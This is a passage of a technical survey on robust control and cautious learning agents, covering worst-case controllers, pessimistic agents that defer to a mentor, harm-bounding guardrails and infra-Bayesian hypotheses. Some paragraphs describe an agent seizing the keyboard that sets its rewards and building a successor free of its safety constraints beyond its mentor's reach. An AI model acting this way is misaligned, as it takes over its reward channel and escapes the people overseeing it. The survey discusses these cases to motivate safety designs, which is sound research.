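The next state can be large only if the product L(t)|x(t)|, which Ho calls the exposure, is large. With D = 3 and x(1) = 1, nature has the following options:

| x(2) | Surviving interval | Exposure | Largest possible size of x(3) |
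|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 3.75 | 2.875 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 only | 0 | 1 |

Once x(2) exceeds 2, any further increase shortens the interval by an equal amount. Nature can either reach the peak of 4 immediately, which reveals a, or keep x(2) smaller and reach at most 3 at the next step.

For the general case, let r = L(t)|x(t)|/2, y = |x(t+1)| and q = L(t+1)|x(t)|. Ho proves that y + q ≤ r + 1, which is the trade-off in the table. It follows that qy ≤ q(r + 1 − q), and this is at most 2r because q can exceed neither 2 nor 2r. Dividing by |x(t)| gives

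L(t+1) |x(t+1)| ≤ L(t) ≤ 2D

If x(t) is 0, the same bound holds because the next state has size at most 1 and the interval stays the same. The exposure therefore never exceeds 2D, and the state never exceeds D + 1.

For an interval that isn't centred on 0, the lowest peak the controller can guarantee is 1 plus half the interval's width. If a lies between 10 and 12, this peak is 2, even though a deviation would grow at least tenfold at every step without control. If a lies between −3 and 3, it is 4. Strong instability doesn't raise the guaranteed peak if its strength is known, because the problem puts no limit on the input.

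The result also depends on the parameter a staying fixed. If a could change at every step, nature could choose the extreme value that reinforces the controller's input each time. With D = 3, nature could drive the state to at least 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on, whatever the controller did. A robust MDP, which lets nature recombine the models, would therefore raise the lowest peak the controller can guarantee from 4 to infinity.

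### Probing, early commitment and optimism

The midpoint controller never experiments and has no mentor to query, so it learns only from the deviations that disturbances cause. Many other learning methods deliberately disturb the system to gain information, but Ho shows that doing so here makes the guarantee worse.

Suppose the controller begins with a probe, an input of size h while the state is still 0. Nature can push in the same direction, so the state reaches 1 + h. At the next step, nature multiplies this state by D and adds 1, for a peak of 1 + (1 + h)D. The controller learns about a only after this step, when the probe has already enlarged the state. With D = 3, a probe of size 1 raises the peak from 4 to 7.

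In another common design, the controller experiments and then commits to a fixed rule u(t) = −k x(t). If its test inputs never exceed 1 while the state is 0, nature can cancel each one with an opposite disturbance, so the state stays at 0 and the controller learns nothing. When D is at least 1, whatever k the controller then chooses, some possible a differs from it by at least 1, and the state can grow without limit. Nature cannot cancel test inputs larger than 1, but these push the state above 2, so the peak is at least 1 + 2D.

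A controller can avoid this dilemma by waiting to experiment until something moves the state. Ho describes a controller that waits in this way, then applies a probe of size D + 3 and commits two steps later. Its peak is finite but grows with the square of D. For D = 3, the peak is between 19 and 31.

Optimism doesn't help the controller choose among the surviving values of a, although it would lead the robot in the previous section to explore the shortcut. A controller that knew a could guarantee the same peak from a given state for every value of a, so all the surviving values look equally promising, and the choice depends on how the controller breaks ties. If it always picks an end of the interval, its peak is at least 4D − 1.

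With D = 3, suppose such a controller picks 3 when the state is 1, so it applies an input of −3. Nature moves the state to −5, which leaves a between −3 and −1. Whichever end the controller picks now, the true a can be the other end, so the estimate can be off by 2. The next state can then have size 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

If the controller is also designed to keep its inputs small, optimism gives a definite choice, the surviving value closest to 0. Even then, the peak is at least 2D − 1 when D is 3 or more.

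| Controller | Peak, D = 3 | Peak, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 11 |
| Midpoint after a first probe of size 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Test inputs up to 1, then commit | unlimited | unlimited |
| Larger test inputs, then commit | at least 7 | at least 21 |
| Optimism that prefers small inputs | at least 5 | at least 19 |
| Optimism that picks an end of the interval | at least 11 | at least 39 |

These figures are for disturbances that work against the controller at every step, so they don't show how often the other methods would do worse under ordinary random noise.

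### How much depends on judging by the peak

Ho draws these conclusions only for the peak deviation. If the cost is instead the sum of the squared deviations, the best worst-case controller may probe. Ho cites work by Anders Rantzer that proves this for some systems, even when the cost does not include the inputs. A large deviation may be worthwhile under this cost if it reduces many later ones, whereas later control cannot lower a peak that has already occurred.

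The midpoint controller can accumulate a large total deviation. In the example where the state stays at 0.25, the deviations add up to 250 over 1,000 steps. A controller designed for a = 1 would cancel the deviation at once, for a total of 0.25. The midpoint controller's regret therefore grows in proportion to time, although its peak guarantee is the best possible.

Ho also adds increasingly large probes to the midpoint controller at increasingly long intervals. With a suitable schedule, the regret in total deviation grows only with the square root of time, so the controller with probes eventually beats the plain midpoint controller on this measure. But its peak is infinite because the probes grow without limit.

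The right measure depends on what a deviation does. If exceeding a limit once would destroy the equipment, the right measure is the peak. If deviations only waste fuel, their total is a better measure, and the case against probing is much weaker. The two aims may also conflict less than these examples suggest. Ho's proof requires the controller to use the midpoint only when the exposure is at its maximum of 2D, so at other times the controller may be able to reduce the total without raising the peak.

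### Chasing consistent models

The midpoint controller is a special case of a method for much more general systems. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) divides the task between two routines. One selects a model that fits all the data so far. The other supplies a controller for that model, and this controller must still work if the model is slightly wrong. After each observation, the agent updates the selection and applies the corresponding controller.

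The selection must not move more than the data require, a condition Ho and colleagues call consistent model chasing. Between any two times, its total movement may be at most γ times the distance between the consistent sets at those times. This distance is how far the most remote point of the earlier set lies from the later set. If the data rule nothing out, the selection must stay where it is.

The midpoint of an interval satisfies this condition with γ = 1. In the run with a = 2, the midpoint moves from 0 to 2.25, then to 1.75, then to 2, a total distance of 3. That is less than 5, the distance from the final interval to −3, the farthest point of the original interval.

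A mistake is any step at which the system violates its requirements, for example by leaving a safe range. Suppose the controller makes at most M mistakes as long as its model stays within ρ of the right one, and let d be the largest distance between any two candidate models. Ho and colleagues prove that

number of mistakes ≤ M (2γd/ρ + 1)

We can show that the number of mistakes is finite by dividing the run into stretches during which the selected model moves by at most ρ. The model selected at the end of a stretch fits everything that happened during it. The stretch could therefore have occurred if that model were true and the controller had used estimates within ρ of it, so it contains at most M mistakes. Since the total movement is limited, so is the number of stretches. This argument holds even if the controller never finds the true model.

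In the scalar system with D = 3, suppose a state above 2.5 in size counts as a mistake. If the estimate is within 1/2 of a, the size of each state is at most 1 plus half the size of the previous one. Starting from 4, the next two states are at most 3 and 2.5 in size, so the controller makes at most two mistakes. With M = 2, γ = 1, d = 6 and ρ = 1/2, the general bound is 50 mistakes, but the midpoint controller makes at most three because the transition after the first mistake narrows the interval to less than 0.8.

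The same paper also bounds the size of the state, at about 638 for this system. The 2026 theorem reduces that bound to 4. Such general bounds show that the controller's failures are limited, but they can be a poor guide to how well it performs.

With several unknown parameters, the method works best if the consistent sets are convex, which they are if the parameters enter the equations linearly, as they do for many robot arms. The selection can then be the Steiner point, a kind of centre that generalises the midpoint and for which γ grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The nearest point that still fits the data is easier to compute, but its proven γ grows faster than exponentially. For sets that aren't convex, Ho and colleagues give a weaker bound on mistakes, and this bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

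### Swinging up a pole

Ho and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a cart with a pole hanging from it. The controller had to swing the pole up and balance it by moving the cart, without being given the masses of the cart and the pole, the length of the pole, or the friction. The cart's mass, for example, could be anything from 0.1 to 5, and the pole's length from 0.05 to 1. The controller received noisy measurements 50 times a second, had to keep the cart within 0.6 metres of the centre, and could not restart after a failed attempt.

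There were 900 runs, which combined different true parameters with different random noise. The table gives the share of runs in which the pole was up by a given time:

| Time | Controller with the true parameters | Controller that had to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 6 seconds | 40% | 20% |
| 12 seconds | 99% | 80% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 95% |
| 50 seconds | 100% | 100% |

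One in five runs with the learning controller took longer than 12 seconds, so the paper understates the difference when it calls the controller only marginally slower. Still, the controller always succeeded within 50 seconds of first interacting with the system. About ten runs, all at the highest noise level, violated the limits on position or acceleration.

For comparison, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed more than 16 hours of simulated practice on a version of the task without these restrictions. But PPO had to learn without the equations of motion, while the other controller lacked only their parameter values. The comparison therefore shows how valuable the equations are, but not how the method would compare with a Bayesian controller that had the same equations and a prior over the parameter values.

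### More than one dimension

The exact result covers only a single state variable. For a state with n components and an unknown matrix in place of a, Ho conjectures that nature can force about one spike per direction, so that the lowest guaranteed peak grows like Dⁿ, up to factors that depend on n. The exact value is unknown even for two components, where nature may gain by accepting a smaller spike now to preserve uncertainty for a larger one later. This never helps nature in one dimension.

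It is also unclear what should replace the midpoint. The midpoint of an interval is both its Steiner point and the point that minimises the greatest distance to any point in the set. These two points can differ in higher dimensions, and the scalar result does not show which is better.

Even in the scalar problem, the exact lowest peak is unknown when the state's starting distance s from 0 is strictly between 0 and 1. When s is at least 1, the lowest peak is the larger of s and 1 + Ds.

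### Electricity grids with an unknown layout

The operator of a local electricity grid has to keep the voltage within limits everywhere, but may not know exactly how the lines are connected. Some grids change their layout as often as every hour. *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies consistent model chasing to this problem. It represents the grid as a matrix that describes how the operator's adjustments at each point affect the voltages at all the others. The agent tracks which matrices fit the measurements, selects one of them, and chooses adjustments that would keep the voltages within limits even if that matrix were slightly wrong.

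They proved that the number of steps with a voltage violation is finite if the grid follows a simplified linear model and the operator has enough capacity to correct the voltages. The bound is useless for the grid they simulated, which has 56 connection points and therefore more than 1,500 unknown numbers. They selected the nearest matrix that fits the data, and the γ proven for this rule has more than 2,400 digits. They also gave the operator less than half the capacity that the theorem requires, so the evidence for the method comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

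The simulation used real data on demand and solar power, measured every six seconds for a day, which amounts to about 14,400 steps. The table gives the number of steps with a violation, averaged over four initial guesses where the layout was unknown:

| Model of the grid | Layout unknown | Layout known |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 662 | 88 |
| Nonlinear, more realistic | 16 | 0 |

In the linear model, not knowing the layout raised the share of steps with a violation from 0.6% to 4.6%. The number of such steps varied widely with the initial guess, with a standard deviation of 435. When the agent knew how the first 14 points were connected, the average number rose to 917 in the linear model but fell to 0.5 in the nonlinear model.

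If the layout changes during operation, there may be no model that fits both the old and new measurements, which leaves the consistent set empty. Yeh and colleagues use an empty set as a signal to discard the data and start again. In a test with the linear model, they rerouted two lines halfway through the day, and the agent detected the change and reset itself.

As the first section noted, a controller can also keep using wrong models without detecting the error. Suppose a = 2 in the scalar system, the state is 1, and a disturbance of −1.5 exceeds the assumed limit. The next state is 0.5, and the midpoint controller concludes that a lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which excludes the true value. If the next disturbance is 1, no value of a fits all the data, so the controller can detect the error. If the next disturbance is 0, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 1.5, and the controller continues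 with only wrong models.

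## A pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor

In many problems, unlike the control problem in the previous section, no observation rules out a model with certainty. For such problems, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that uses Bayesian weights to decide which models to consider, then plans for the worst of those. The agent also has a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action in its place.

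The agent starts with a countable set of models and a prior that gives each some weight. In these models, the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history, so the agent may never see the same state twice, and one mistake may do permanent damage. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a model is its expected average future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

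### One decision with four models

At each step, the agent updates its weights and ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the highest value in the worst of them:

π_β = argmax_π min { V_ν(π) : ν is one of the models kept }

Suppose a robot delivers parcels one after another. It can take a road it knows well or a bridge it has never crossed. A delivered parcel is worth 1 and a lost one almost nothing, so the payoff of each route is roughly its chance of delivery. There are four models:

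| Model | Weight | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary Bayesian takes the bridge, which delivers 74.5% of parcels on average. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β:

| β | Models kept | Worst case, bridge | Worst case, road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | Bridge |
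| 0.80 | A, B | 0.7 | 0.5 | Bridge |
| 0.90 | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.5 | Road |
| 0.96 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.5 | Road |

The choice changes at β = 0.85, where models A and B no longer exceed the threshold and the agent has to add C.

Two details of the design weaken the agent's guarantee. Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, arguing that some deterministic policy is always optimal. This is true for a single model, but not when a policy is judged by its worst case over several models, as the fair coin in the a/b example showed. The algorithm in their appendix also takes the minimum over models separately at each step of its lookahead. The worst-case model can therefore change from step to step, which can make the computed value too low, as in the two-step task in the section on robust MDPs.

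### When the agent asks

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world at random according to its weights. It also draws a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, from a separate set with its own weights. It then calculates X, the value the mentor would achieve if both were true, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It defers if

X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number. It also defers if Y = 0, which means that every policy might earn nothing.

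Suppose β is 0.9, the robot is certain that the mentor would take the bridge, and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. Y is 0.5. If the robot draws model A, X is 0.9, and it defers with probability 0.4/2 = 0.2. If it draws B, it defers with probability 0.1, and if it draws C or D, it never defers. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the robot defers on about one parcel in seven. If it were certain that the mentor would take the road, it would never defer.

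Once the mentor has sent one parcel safely across the bridge, the weights of A, B and C are about 0.725, 0.235 and 0.040, and D has almost none. The combined weight of A and B now exceeds the threshold without C, so the robot starts to use the bridge. With β = 0.96, their combined weight would be just short of the threshold after one delivery, and the robot would need to see a second one before using the bridge.

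### A pessimist without a mentor

Without a mentor, the robot with β = 0.9 would take the road forever, even if model A were true and the robot could deliver nine parcels in ten by the bridge. All the models predict the same results for the road, so their weights are unchanged after 1,000 parcels. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because even a plan to try the bridge once and return to the road after a loss does worse in model C than staying on the road. No disturbance will push the robot onto the bridge, so the mentor has to supply the information about the bridge.

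Bayesian agents can also explore too little. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that a policy that is optimal under a prior may never become optimal in the true world if the agent expects to lose too much reward by exploring. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world must explore so much that it eventually tries every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

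An agent without a mentor may still have a safe way to do nothing. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can abstain and already has a policy that works on familiar inputs. It explores only on inputs close to familiar ones, where it can be sure that a mistake would not be catastrophic. Plaut proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore and its average regret cannot shrink to zero.

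### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two theorems about the long run. They assume that the true world μ has positive weight in the agent's prior, that the mentor's actual policy has positive weight among the hypotheses about the mentor, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Then, with probability 1,

lim inf [ V_μ(π_β) − V_μ(π_mentor) ] ≥ 0

and the probability of deferring tends to 0. In other words, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to nothing.

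The proof relies on the fact that, in Bayesian learning, if the truth has positive prior weight, every other model either loses all its weight in the limit or comes to make the same predictions as the truth about what the agent will observe. The models the agent keeps therefore become accurate about its own behaviour. If the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, so it would repeatedly observe the results of the mentor's choices. The models it keeps would then also become accurate about the mentor's policy. Because the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case value, it could not keep choosing a clearly worse one.

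The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1, and tails gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

The theorem compares what the agent and the mentor would earn from the agent's current situation onwards, so if the agent has already done something irreversible, the mentor would have to start from there too. The theorem gives no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up. It also doesn't imply that the agent ever stops asking. For example, if the agent asked with probability 1/t at step t, this probability would tend to 0 but the agent would keep asking forever.

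### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of accident. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. But the agent's set of candidate models must include every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must also fit within those limits.

The set then contains a model μ_E that is identical to the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. Until E happens, μ_E predicts as well as the true model, so the ratio c of its weight to the true model's weight stays the same. The models the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β. If μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, the agent must keep it, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either prefers another action or, if every action scores 0, defers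 to the mentor.

This argument fails only if the truth loses so much weight that μ_E drops out as well. The inverse of the truth's posterior cannot be expected to grow, like the wealth of the gambler who bets against a correct model. The chance that the truth's weight ever falls to a fraction δ of its prior weight w(μ) is therefore at most δ. It follows that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

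If the mentor would never cause E, then E probably never happens. The guarantee covers only first occurrences, so if the mentor causes an accident once, the agent may repeat it. It also covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, but it may be too hard to check.

Cohen and Hutter have advanced AI systems in mind. Suppose an agent's rewards depend on what its operators type. In one model, the rewards depend on the operators' satisfaction, and in another, on the keys they press. The two models fit the data equally well until someone interferes with the keyboard. An agent that considers only the second model has a reason to seize the keyboard. If it also considers the first, it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard in the worst case.

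### How high to set the threshold

The bound can require a β very close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, and describing E takes 20 bits. Then c is about one in a million. Even if the true model starts with nearly all the weight, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of about 0.99999999.

An agent with such a β also has to consider many absurd models. These could include one in which all rewards stop at step 1,000, which takes few bits to describe and fits the first 999 steps perfectly. If the agent still keeps this model at step 1,000, every action has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has to defer to the mentor even though nothing unusual has happened.

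michaelcohen (2020), in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, finds it unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that we could trust. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that such an agent might always defer. The theorem rules this out in the long run for any fixed β, but without a rate of convergence the long run may be too long to matter.

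*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by an author of the 2020 result, suggests limiting pessimism to certain questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but average over its candidate models when it considers whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would reduce the drawbacks of pessimism, but someone would have to know in advance which questions are dangerous, and the original theorem was attractive because it did not require that.

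*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) simulates agents that choose between options that may be traps. When the world was fairly safe, an agent that planned for the worst had much higher regret than Bayesian agents. But Bayesian agents that wrongly expected a safe world kept choosing the trap.

The other main objection is that nobody can run this agent. Updating the weights of infinitely many models is intractable unless the set is very simple, and michaelcohen warns that approximations may not preserve the safety results. A small set would be easier to handle but might not contain the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen then, which the two-type deck illustrates. If the two types are equally common but the agent considers only the decks with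 shares of 2/3 and 1/3, each card doubles or halves its odds at random. The agent will become almost certain of one deck, then of the other, and so on forever.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent is a simpler successor that maximises an ordinary Bayesian average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If an action has a probability p of leading to −L forever, its value is at most

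1 − p(L + 1)

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to lower a policy's value to −1. When even the best policy has a value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the value recovers.

The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor so it can learn from what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as the best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The 2020 theorem gives no rate and covers only one mentor. The safety result is also stronger. If L is large enough for the complexity of an event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does, however complex the true world is.

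However, mentors would choose many of the actions for a long time. In the proof's schedule, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable either. It also avoids new events, harmless or harmful, so it can never be the first to achieve something that its mentors cannot. And it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

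### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use plausible models for a narrower purpose, as a guardrail that checks each action another system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. In a vote, the majority may overrule that member. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, but this lets one member with an implausible theory block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough.

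It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call this set S_α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max { P(harm | theory i) : i ∈ S_α }

The reason is the same as in Cohen and Hutter's proof. The true model's weight probably never falls low enough for it to drop out of S_α, and while it is in the set, the maximum is at least the true probability.

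In the robot's case, harm is the loss of a parcel on the bridge, and its probability under the posterior average is 0.255. With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps models A and B, so the bound is 0.3. With α = 0.1 it also keeps C and the bound is 0.7, and with α = 0.04 it keeps all four and the bound is 1. If model C is true, a guarantee at the 90% level needs an α below 0.01, so the bound is 1 and gives the robot no information. The required α depends on the true model's weight, but the planner has to choose α without knowing which model is true.

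If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works. The bound is the harm probability of the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. For the bridge, that theory is model B, so the bound is 0.3. This would be too low if model C were true, because the rule is reliable only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

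Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features, each either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add 1 to the arm's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Rewards vary randomly around the average, and the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit C, and the episode ends if it rejects them all.

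The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and limit. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The simpler rule was about as cautious as a low α, although its assumption of independent data did not hold. Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

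This is weak evidence for the method. Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires an α below 0.0001, close to the end of the range at which the guardrail blocked almost everything. But the test also favoured the plain average, because the hidden list was drawn from the agent's prior. A cautious bound should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

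Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They hope to make the calculations feasible by training neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for cautious theories. The bound would then depend on the accuracy of these networks, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

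## Infra-Bayesian agents

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the true world is among the agent's candidate models. An agent in the real world can hardly meet this condition. The world contains the agent itself, and often other equally complex agents, so a complete model of it wouldn't fit inside the agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds that an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up its own next action and then do something else, logically contradicting the model. Misspecification, where the true world is missing from the candidate models, is therefore normal for such an agent.

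*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example of what this can do to a Bayesian agent. At each toss of a coin, the agent can bet on heads or tails, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or stay out and get 0. It considers two models, in which heads has probability 0.9 or 0.4, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The true probability is 0.6. A sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads is about ten billion times as likely under the 0.4 model as under the 0.9 model. The agent becomes almost certain of 0.4, bets on tails every time, and loses 0.2 per toss on average. If it believed the 0.9 model, which fits the data worse, it would bet on heads and gain 0.2 per toss on average. The posterior doesn't show that both models are wrong, because it only compares them with each other.

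A longer list of models does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent considers every model in which the probabilities of the next observation, 0 or 1, depend only on its latest action. It takes a bad action as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and a good action from then on. In any model where the observations are random, the pattern soon breaks, so the agent wastes little more than two turns on average. By the usual standard, the agent has learned every random model on the list. But if the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

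### Hypotheses that leave things open

In 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a credal set of distributions rather than a complete model. Such a hypothesis is true if the world's behaviour stays within the set. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" allows any values for the other bits. An agent can therefore use what it knows about part of the world without modelling the rest.

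A partial description can be true even when every complete model on the list is false. In the coin game, "the chance of heads is always at least 0.55" is true. It would still be true if that chance drifted between 0.55 and 0.9, or depended on the agent's earlier bets. Several hypotheses can also be true together, since "the chance of heads is always at least 0.5" is true too, though less useful.

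Within each hypothesis Hᵢ the agent assumes the worst, and it can have a prior that gives Hᵢ a weight wᵢ. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ min { E_P[u(π)] : P ∈ Hᵢ }

where u(π) is what the policy earns. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bayesian average. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the maximin rule.

Suppose the agent gives weight w to "the chance of heads is always at least 0.55" and weight 1 − w to "anything can happen". Betting on heads is worth at least 0.1 under the first hypothesis and at least −1 under the second, so its value is 0.1w − (1 − w). The agent bets on heads if w is above 10/11 and otherwise doesn't bet.

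The weights are harder to interpret than a Bayesian's. Two hypotheses can both be true, so wᵢ can't be the probability that Hᵢ is the true one. Kosoy has suggested two readings. The weights could come from a prior over complete models that are too complicated to use, with each model replaced by a simpler set that contains it. Or they could express how much it matters to do well under each hypothesis, with less weight on complicated ones because they take longer to learn. On the second reading the weights are a design choice, so a planner could justify them even without being able to defend a prior over models.

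### Keeping the value of what did not happen

As in the worthless signal example, an agent that conditions each distribution separately may abandon a good plan. Such an agent discards how likely each distribution made the observation and what its plan would have earned if it had observed something else, both of which Kosoy and Appel's update keeps.

They use affine measures. An affine measure is a pair (m, b), in which m assigns a weight to every possible history, like a probability distribution whose total need not be 1, and the offset b is a number. If f(h) is what the agent earns on history h, the pair gives f the value

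Σ_h m(h) f(h) + b

A hypothesis is now a set of such pairs, and the lowest value that any of them gives f is the lower expectation of f. Before the agent has observed anything, each m is an ordinary distribution and every offset is 0. When the agent learns that the history belongs to a set L, it changes each pair as follows:

- It keeps the weights m(h) of the histories in L and sets all others to 0, without scaling the remaining weights back up to 1.
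- It adds Σ m(h) g(h) to the offset, where the sum runs over the histories outside L and g(h) is what its plan would have earned on h.

In the example of the worthless signal, the agent knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3 but not how X relates to Y, and it earns 1 for a correct prediction of Y. It has seen X = 0, and its plan was to predict 1 after X = 1. Every distribution in its set is a mixture of four extreme ones, so it only needs to check those:

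| When X is 0 | Weight left on Y = 1 | Weight left on Y = 0 | Offset | Predict 1 | Toss a coin | Predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only if Y = 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only if Y = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent keeps predicting 1, which preserves its original guarantee of 2/3. Ordinary conditioning would turn the third row into certainty that Y = 0, which is why the agent tossed a coin. Here that distribution keeps only a third of its weight and has an offset of 2/3 for the cases in which X would have been 1 and the prediction correct, so it is no longer a reason against predicting 1.

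A final step rescales all the values so that earning nothing is worth 0 and earning 1 for certain is worth 1. In the example, the agent divides by 2/3, so the values in the last row become 1, 1/2 and 0. The ranking stays the same, but the 1 is no longer a probability of success.

The update also works for the card game with one draw. Suppose the agent has drawn a type 1 card and would have guessed type 2 if it had drawn a type 2 card. Deck 1 then has a weight of 2/3 and no offset, while deck 2 has a weight of 1/3 and an offset of 2/3. Guessing type 1 is worth 2/3 with either deck, but a coin toss is worth only 1/3 with deck 1. The agent therefore uses the card it has drawn, although the draw ruled out neither deck.

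To be consistent in this way, the agent has to know its payoffs and what it would have done after every observation it did not make. If it had planned to predict 0 after X = 1, the offsets would be different, and after X = 0 it would find that predicting 0 guarantees 1/3 and predicting 1 guarantees nothing. The update therefore makes the agent consistent with its plan even if the plan is bad.

The update doesn't break ties either. In an earlier example from Grünwald and Halpern, an observation rules out the worst model, in which every rule succeeds with probability 1/3. After the update, that model has zero weight but keeps an offset of 1/3. This caps the lower expectation of every action at 1/3, so the agent is still indifferent between the better and the worse action in the remaining model.

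### How fast the agent can learn

A hypothesis helps an agent only if the agent can find out that it is worth relying on. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how long this takes. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action a, sees an observation o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M gives a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations for each action a, and it is true if nature always uses a distribution from that set. Nature can pick a different one in every round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The best guarantee under M is

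G(M) = max_a min { E_P[r(a, o)] : P ∈ M(a) }

The agent's regret against M is T × G(M) minus its expected total reward under the worst behaviour that M allows. This is more lenient than regret against the best action in hindsight, which can grow exponentially with episode length in some robust MDPs. If an agent has low regret against every hypothesis on its list, its average reward is at least about as high as the best guarantee among the true hypotheses.

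With only a few actions, a simple strategy from *Performance guarantees* is enough. The agent picks the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others at random, less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.6 for some action. The agent's trials of that action will then average at least about 0.6, whatever nature does, and the agent will prefer a different action only if its average is at least as high.

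An infra-Bayesian agent has many sets of probabilities, and past frequencies help it find out which of them it can rely on. An agent in a robust MDP cannot learn this way because it has only one set.

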